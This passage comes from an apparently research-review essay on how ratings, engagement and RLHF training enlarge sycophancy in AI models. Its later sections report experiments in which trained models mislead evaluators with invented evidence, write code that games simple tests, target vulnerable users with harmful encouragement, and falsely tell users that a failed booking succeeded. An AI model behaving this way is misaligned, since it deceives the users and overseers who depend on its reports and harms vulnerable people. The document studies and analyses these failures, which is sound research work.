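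An ordinary A/B test mixes these two effects, even if it runs for months. Hohnhold and colleagues separated them by showing both groups identical ads at the end, so any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience. To track the change during the experiment, they also showed the new version to a different random set of users each day. These users normally saw the old version, so comparing them with people who had seen the new version all along measured how much those people had learned.

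*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users' willingness to click on ads changed gradually and then settled at a new level. It depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. A short test would have favored more ads, but Google changed how it ranks ads and, over two years, cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

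In this case, quality did affect later behavior, but the behavior was clicking on ads rather than returning to Google, and the quality was not the accuracy of anyone's beliefs. The conditions for learning were nearly ideal. Someone who clicks on an ad for running shoes sees within seconds whether the page sells them, knows the ad brought her there, and repeats the experience many times. Even so, the studies usually took about three months each.

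Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep a "holdout" group who see none of their experimental changes, so they can measure the combined effect of many changes over a long time. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how members' behavior changes over time when they see different ads. A company that makes an AI assistant could similarly keep some users on a more candid version for a year. But users whose questions give them no feedback on the answers would still get none from the experiment.

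### Where return visits are informative

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models the same problem in the news business. Consumers reasonably take a report that fits their expectations as a sign of a good source, so a firm that wants a reputation for quality slants its reports toward what its customers already believe. This may leave everyone worse off. The bias shrinks when consumers get independent evidence of what is true. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) contrasts a foreign war, whose outcome may be unclear for years, with a weather forecast, which people can check the next day.

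By the same reasoning, retention should be most informative when an assistant writes code, gives directions or explains how to fix a dripping tap, since the user can see whether the answer worked. It should be a poor guide to accuracy on history, politics, personal conflicts or the long-term effects of a diet, where agreement may be the only evidence a user has. Medical questions can be of either kind, since a patient may quickly notice that a rash cream does not work but never learn whether a supplement protected her heart.

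Even on questions that users can check, experience is a weak signal of which assistant is more accurate when both are competent. Suppose one is wrong 5% of the time and the other 10%, and during a month-long test each user learns whether four answers were correct. About 81% of users of the better assistant would see no errors, as would about 66% of users of the worse one. A company with millions of users could detect a resulting difference in retention, but it could not easily tell whether errors or something else, such as habit, price or a friendlier tone, caused it. Trust that a user builds up on coding questions may also carry over to history questions, where she can't check the answers.

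Return visits also cannot show whether users are getting better at thinking. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of chess players who used AI feedback. Chess gives players a clear result after every game, yet some improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use the feedback.

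## What large collections of ratings and surveys show

The experiments so far each involved at most a few thousand people, who often read answers that researchers had written to a plan. Developers and ranking sites have far larger records of people choosing between two answers to ordinary questions. To learn which answers people tend to prefer, researchers label the answers in thousands of these pairs, for instance as longer, friendlier or more accurate, and check which labels predict the choice.

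### Agreement as a predictor of the winner

Researchers had suspected for some years that human raters favor answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Each feature φ took the value 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted this model:

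P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the reward model's formula from the first section, with the gap between the two scores split into named parts. Each weight α measures how much its feature increases an answer's chance of being chosen. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

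No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, although sounding authoritative had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also won more often, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to someone who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected it and explained why it was wrong, while the other argued persuasively that it was true. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They were judging replies to somebody else, so flattery is unlikely to explain why they sometimes preferred the false argument. Some of them probably found it more convincing. The false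 argument was also unusually good, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

The 23-feature analysis, however, labels agreement the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so its weight on agreement reflects both good answers and sycophantic ones.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a language model to grade whether replies agree or push back appropriately. The grader first assesses each claim the user makes. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, and "remote work is more productive" is contested. Other claims are valid, partly valid, matters of faith or values, or impossible to verify, such as a report that the user's boss yelled at him. The grader then rates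 the reply's agreeableness on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

The researchers applied this to 41,783 conversations from three datasets and measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer. The margin in the last column is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

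| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had asked the question | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website, judging answers to their own questions | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, choosing among four answers | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

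Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When the answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

The margins varied a good deal with the kind of claim the user had made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
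| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If people chose on accuracy alone, they would prefer agreeable answers when the user's claim is valid and disagreeing answers when it is invalid. Community Alignment comes closest to this pattern. On Chatbot Arena, agreeable answers did best when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. One of the paper's examples of a moral view that calls for pushback comes from a tenant who wants to use several accounts to wreck a negligent landlord's ratings. A Chatbot Arena visitor in his position is voting on whether he is in the right, whereas a Community Alignment annotator works within a project about differing values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think such differences in setting affect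 what people choose.

The contrast is less clear than those two figures suggest. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the individual margins are uncertain. American annotators in Community Alignment also favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user had made an invalid factual claim. On Chatbot Arena, agreeable answers lost slightly (−3.5) when a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, perhaps because people who invite criticism are more willing to vote for it.

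Raters' overall preference for agreement is partly justified, because they evidently penalize answers that wrongly contradict the user. On Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer pushed back inappropriately in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the preferred answer did so in 2.2%. Inappropriate agreement made less difference, appearing only in the preferred answer in 10.9% of comparisons and only in the rejected answer in 8.8%. That gap was 2.1 points, compared with 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

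Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. This seems right but incomplete. Choices that tracked accuracy would have counted against inappropriate agreement, and people's choices did not do so overall in any of the three datasets. Small margins also matter more once a developer trains on them, since training can enlarge a bias. Even deserved agreement might cause trouble, because a model that sees mostly valid claims could learn to agree with claims in general. The researchers suggest checking which kinds of claims a dataset contains and rebalancing it before training, though they did not train a model to test this.

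The grader is another source of uncertainty. It matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 test examples, and in every mismatch it had flagged agreement that the humans accepted. Two other language models regraded the same data and also found positive margins in all three datasets. But when judging which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, any two graders matched only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors shrink the measured margins, so the true margins may be somewhat larger.

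Cleaning up preference data would not remove every source of sycophancy. Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers during training, and the same paper tests what happens when the judging models' instructions promote pleasant-sounding values. The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony favored answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on the opposite instructions. Results for 20 randomly chosen values were mixed.

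Personal information had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 existing models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to elicit such agreement, so the increase may be smaller in ordinary use.

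### What voters on ranking sites favor

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. Arena reported more than 82 million votes by June 2026, and companies follow the rankings closely.

Users tend to prefer longer answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* estimated that, of several features of style, length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of headings. Lists and bold type helped a little. Tone also mattered, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative ones. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

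*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web before answering. Answers with more citations were more likely to win. For about 800 conversations, the study used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. Voters who checked the links would presumably have penalized both irrelevant and contradictory citations, so most voters probably took the presence of a citation as sufficient evidence.

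Answers were more likely to win if they cited technical forums, community blogs or social media, and less likely if they cited Wikipedia. Visitors may have had good reason to prefer answers with other sources. When Miroyan and colleagues read the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too dated for news. One visitor who asked about sports news, for example, preferred the answer that cited a news outlet.

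The votes partly reflect substance. A model without web access lost to the searching models in 40% of votes and won in 29%, with the rest ties, and it did worst on simple factual questions. Answer length also affected votes less than half as much on those questions as on the whole dataset. But only about a fifth of the questions were factual lookups. The others asked for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing, where it is harder to say which answer is correct. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

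### How ranking sites correct for style

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published a correction for style in August of that year. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. The ordinary ranking uses the reward model's formula, with a strength β for each model in place of a score for each answer. The corrected version adds a term for style:

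P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so an answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) gets a *z* of 0.02 against one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens gets 0.33 against one of 20. The calculation estimates γ and all the strengths together, so a model that wins mainly by writing longer answers gets a lower β.

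After this correction, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Later, extending the correction to tone and emoji lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That version had already caused a dispute in April 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site also added the publicly released version to its rankings.

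Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the style correction. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more corrections from May 2026, for votes on comparisons that appear in the middle of an ordinary chat. In these comparisons, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

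The corrections assume that style and substance are separable. But a longer answer may win because it shows the reasoning a reader needs, in which case the correction takes away credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling it would require randomized trials. The same doubt applies to the citation results, which Miroyan and colleagues call purely correlational, because answers with many citations may also be more thorough in ways that nobody measured. Adjusting for length or emoji also can't identify an answer that is wrong or that wins by taking the user's side.

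In July 2026, Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as by votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. The same month, it introduced rankings that use reward models based on millions of its users' votes. Those scores could easily reflect the voters' tastes in style.

### What people say they want

People who describe in their own words how an AI should behave mention truth more than anything else. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes 1,500 such descriptions, each two to five sentences long, from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in many countries. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the descriptions, friendliness and care in 23%, usefulness in 22%, and politeness in 22%. Another 18% said they did not want an AI to be biased or to push them toward a view. These percentages are approximate because a second person who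 independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately with the first.

Respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and others wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted facts they thought political correctness suppressed. An assistant that cited expert consensus would please the first group and might annoy the last. Respondents also often asked for an AI that admits when it is uncertain or does not know. Nahar and colleagues' participants also endorsed this in principle but rated it poorly in practice.

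The simplest explanation is that survey answers are cheap and choices show what people really want. But people may sincerely want the truth and still vote for false answers, because they often cannot tell which answer is true. Suppose a voter would never knowingly choose a falsehood, and she is comparing a plain, correct answer with a polished, false one. She spots the error with probability *d*. When she misses it, she picks the polished answer 60% of the time. The correct answer then wins with probability:

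d + (1 − d) × 0.4

If a voter spots one error in ten, the correct answer wins only 46% of the time. It wins more often than it loses only if she spots more than one in six. She might also favor answers with many citations because she cares about truth but doesn't have time to open the links.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations, which involved models much older than today's. Only 12 of the responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most mistakes. But a user who knew a great deal about Italian comics kept testing the model until he found something it had made up. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but the findings fit the idea that expertise makes votes more accurate.

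A vote combines everything a person wants from an answer. Most of the conversations in the sample were about things like recipes, travel or feelings, where an honest answer and a kind one seldom conflict. When they do conflict, as when a user is wrong about a quarrel, a preference for kindness may decide the vote. Surveys have a different distortion, because respondents write down what comes to mind. They may leave out qualities they take for granted, and news stories about chatbots making things up may have prompted some to mention truthfulness.

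Warren and colleagues' results suggest that many voters would change their vote if they learned which answer to a factual question was correct, but the results don't show what people would do when an answer makes a moral judgment in their favor.

None of these collections records what people believed before they read the answers or after they voted. One PRISM user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. His rating would show that he disliked them, but not whether they made him a little less sure of his view or more sure of it. Someone else might vote for an answer that takes her side and later decide it was too easy on her.

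## How training on ratings enlarges a small bias

In most of the preference data described above, people chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. But developers train assistants to earn the highest reward they can, not to copy raters' choices. If raters choose one kind of answer 55% of the time, an assistant that copied them would give that kind 55% of the time, while one trained hard enough on the resulting reward would give it almost always.

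### How training changes the odds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated how large this effect is. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described in the first section. Suppose the starting model gives answer *y* to a question with probability π₀(y), and the reward model gives that answer a score of r(y). If training strikes the best possible balance between a high score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the new probability is:

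π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, which grows as the developer relaxes the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As β rises, probability shifts toward answers with higher scores.

Now let *A* be 1 for an answer that endorses a user's false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the probability of endorsing the belief by:

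Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Agreement with false beliefs grows exactly when the covariance over the starting model's answers is positive, meaning that the agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than the correcting ones. The same formula works for any other trait of an answer, such as its length or confidence.

Suppose a user believes something false, the model agrees with her 30% of the time before training on ratings, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, that preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β).

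| Optimization pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Chance that the assistant agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 20 | 55 | 96% |

The raters' preference is 55% in every row. Training would enlarge a preference for the truth in the same way. If raters had picked the correction 55% of the time, agreement would have fallen from 30% to about 5% at β = 10.

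The example assumes that the reward gap is the same for every pair of answers and that their scores differ in no other way. The result still holds when answers differ in clarity or length, as long as those qualities are spread equally among agreeing and correcting answers, because their effects then cancel out. The values of β are illustrative, because how much pressure a given β applies depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. The 55% is similar to the margins in real preference data, but those margins include agreement with true claims.

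Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. The assistant drafts several answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The number of drafts sets the optimization pressure. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scored slightly higher than every correcting one, choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts would raise agreement from 30% to 76%, because the user would see a correction only if all four drafts corrected her. Real scores overlap, so the effect would usually be smaller.

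### What weakens or reverses the effect

Training on ratings adds little agreement with a false belief if the starting model almost never agrees with it. In the example above, a model that endorses a falsehood once in a thousand answers would still do so less than 1% of the time at β = 10. The effect is larger on questions the model answers inconsistently. As models learn more facts, the problem may therefore shrink on factual questions but persist on questions of judgment, such as whether a user treated his sister badly.

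A few outstanding corrections can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5%, which explain the mistake unusually well, score 3. Agreeing answers score higher on average. Training raises agreement from 30% to 37% at β = 1 but cuts it to 13% at β = 2, because stronger training increasingly favors the highest-scoring answers. A few agreeing answers with very high scores would have the opposite effect. A developer therefore can't safely predict the result of heavy training from a light trial run.

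The link between raters and rewards also depends on how well the reward model's formula describes people's choices. If the formula is exact, the average score gap equals the raters' average lean toward agreement, measured in log-odds. Otherwise, a reward model can score correction higher on average even though the raters lean toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues give an example of this, but they also prove that a large enough lean always carries over into the scores.

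Balancing the topics in the data does not remove the bias, because the bias favors whatever the user already thinks. A dataset with equal numbers of questions from supporters and opponents of gun control can teach an assistant to agree with both. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is riskier than training on the judgments of independent annotators.

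### A correction, and a test on real reward models

The paper proposes subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among correcting ones. When m₁ is larger, the right penalty is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

When m₁ is not larger, no penalty is needed. In the 55% example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method departs from ordinary training as little as possible while stopping sycophancy from growing. It does not reduce the sycophancy the assistant already had.

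The penalty requires software that can detect when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. This is difficult because users often only hint at their beliefs, and an answer can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention. Training against an imperfect detector could also teach the assistant to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train an assistant with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several drafts.

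One test measured how often existing reward models favor agreement. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models, the largest about 17 times the size of the smallest, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones.

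The researchers then had another model draft answers to the same questions and picked the draft with the highest score. On questions where the reward favored agreement, the selected answers became more sycophantic as the number of drafts grew. On the other questions, which were the majority, the reward favored the truth, and the selected answers became less sycophantic and more accurate, as the theory predicts. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who rely on ratings, but training would leave users with misconceptions on the remaining questions worse served than before.

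The paper acknowledges that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone, because the researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions. The reward models were also small compared with those that leading companies use.

### When engagement reflects impulse

Clicks and time spent may not reflect any judgment. The potato-chip example in the first section comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a platform that can see only how long its users stay.

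The model splits each user into two decision-makers. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough. The considered self decides whether to visit the platform at all and, when no impulse intervenes, whether to stay. Only the considered self's interests count as the user's welfare. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v*: the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as she remains interested
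- *W*: the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time it takes to consume an item
- *q*: the chance, after each item, that she is still interested
- *p*: the chance that an item triggers an impulse to continue

On average, the user wants 1/(1−q) items and then consumes another p/(1−p) on impulse. Those extra items are worth nothing to her considered self and cost her *W* each. Her average session length *T* and net benefit *S* are therefore:

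T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If *S* would be negative, she stays away and *T* is zero. The table shows invented cases in which *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

| Content | Average session length (items) | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 20 |
| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 10 | 5 |
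| Even more tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more tempting again (q = 0.8, p = 0.92) | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, session length doubles, but the user's benefit doubles in one and halves in the other. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for both. In the last two rows, engagement climbs steadily as the content becomes more tempting, until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Sessions are longest at the level of temptation that leaves her with no benefit.

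The paper's main result is that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for users in only two ways. It may be more tempting, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spread a simple explanation over ten messages would be doing the second, even if its users sent every message deliberately.

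Engagement is a good guide when little of the content is tempting and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much users can lose under these conditions. Suppose no item has more than a 5% chance of triggering an impulse, the average value of the content always stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best sessions last about five items. Then maximizing engagement reduces the user's benefit by at most about 1.2 out of about 10. A dictionary or a map probably comes close to meeting these conditions, but a feed of short videos probably doesn't.

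A platform can use surveys to find out which case applies. Surveys give far less data than clicks, so they are hard to optimize directly, but they can show whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too tempting. Platforms can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against treating the answer as a target, since people who never visit can't regret how long they stayed.

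The model is a theory with no supporting data, and it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the considered self can estimate the value of a visit in advance, including the harm from her own impulses, and that the content does not change during a session. Most importantly for epistemic tools, it defines an item's value as whatever the considered self thinks it is worth, so someone who carefully reads a false answer and values it would count as having benefited. The model therefore explains why people might use a product more than they would like, but not why they might be content with a product that misinforms them.

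### Training on human approval

In several experiments, researchers have trained assistants on approval and then measured their accuracy. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited people to judge two models' work before and after training. One model, a version of Meta's now very old Llama 2, answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The other wrote short programs.

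For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of answers in this task and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed two very simple tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

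| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

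Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of answers that were correct barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, since each question had only two options. The evaluators worked at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

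According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

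### Doubts about the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with this experiment, which they describe in a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the published code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, to almost every question. The cause seemed to be that the code cut each passage down to its first few hundred tokens, which left too little information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model saw only the question, the options and the argument, not the passage.

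Neither model could therefore learn much about which answers were right, but training still rewarded arguments that sounded good. Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model that could read the whole passage, gave the passage to the reward model too, and let the assistant reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as it had in their rerun of the original setup.

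The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people who evaluate answers often can't check long sources either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions this. It also doesn't explain why the assistant itself had to answer without the relevant text, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

In their new experiment, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have judged the improved model more accurately. They found a milder form of the same flaw in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun that task.

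The two experiments together suggest that the effect of training on approval depends heavily on what the judge can check. A reward model built from ordinary people's votes improved accuracy by 23 percentage points when it had access to the source. Without the source, it rewarded persuasion, and many users also lack the source. Chandna and colleagues think the original experiment shows little about training on paid annotators' judgments, but they accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products.

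### Training on simulated users

Experimenting on real users would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, so most researchers simulate users with language models. In the shopping experiment that produced the false claim about 8K televisions, Liang and colleagues measured both the shopper's satisfaction and what she gained. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0 for gain, and one who bought a product that failed her requirement scored −1. If the product met her requirement, her score was the price of the cheapest product that met it divided by the price she paid.

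As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while their real gain fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When they instead gave their ratings after seeing how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and real gain rose together. A language model also simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that its predictions need not be accurate as long as the assistant's sales talk can't influence them, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

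The model trained on immediate ratings also did worse than the untrained model on general tests of truthfulness, although all its training had concerned shopping. In a human study, participants got better outcomes and were more satisfied with the model trained on later ratings than with the one trained on immediate ratings. This result is encouraging for later ratings, though these shoppers always learned how their purchases had turned out.

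The approval of a wider audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages, and the models trained on the winners. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misleading claims, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

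| Messages with misleading or false claims | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election messages with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of the changes El and Zou report are modest in absolute terms, though they emphasize relative increases, such as the 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. More than nine in ten messages remained free of such problems after training. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theorem that training on approval increases a fault only if answers with that fault earn higher rewards than answers without it.

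The gain in popularity appeared with real people as well as simulated audiences. When people compared pairs of sales pitches, they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The training was light, with a single pass through about a thousand products, candidates or news stories, so the experiment does not show how far the faults would grow under the heavier training that companies use.

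### A bias that only a few users have

The formula reweights separately for each question and its context, so training can cause a serious problem even when the average preference across all users is harmless. If an assistant can tell from the context that a user rewards bad advice, training can enlarge the bias for that user alone.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, users discussed a harmful temptation, such as drug use, with a chatbot acting as a therapist. In 2% of conversations, the user's description implied that she was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the simulated user rewarded encouragement. In the other 98%, the simulated users were independent and rewarded sensible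 advice. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behavior in the small group and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions did not mention that users in the small group were gullible.

In another scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage users from going, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

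Williams and colleagues wrote the rules that made their simulated users reward bad behavior, and they concede that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. Their results show what training can do if a few users respond this way, but not how many users do. The pattern also appeared in several versions of Google's Gemma 2, including the largest.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking scenario, though, it stopped the false confirmations but left the assistant discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

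Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration after training. The therapy model that had learned to single out 2% of users scored the same as before. The models trained with added safety examples looked safer on the tests than before but didn't behave much better toward vulnerable users. A company relying on these tests and on average ratings would have seen approval rise and found no reason to hold back the release.

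## What happened in products tuned on ratings and engagement

Faults that appear in small training experiments might not reach commercial products, because companies combine many reward signals, test each release and employ people to try it out. Records of live products, which involve real users and commercial decisions, show whether the faults reach them. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because a company usually changes several things at once and then writes its own account of the result. Companies also run randomized tests, which give strong evidence about causes, but the public mostly learns about them from leaks and summaries.

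### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

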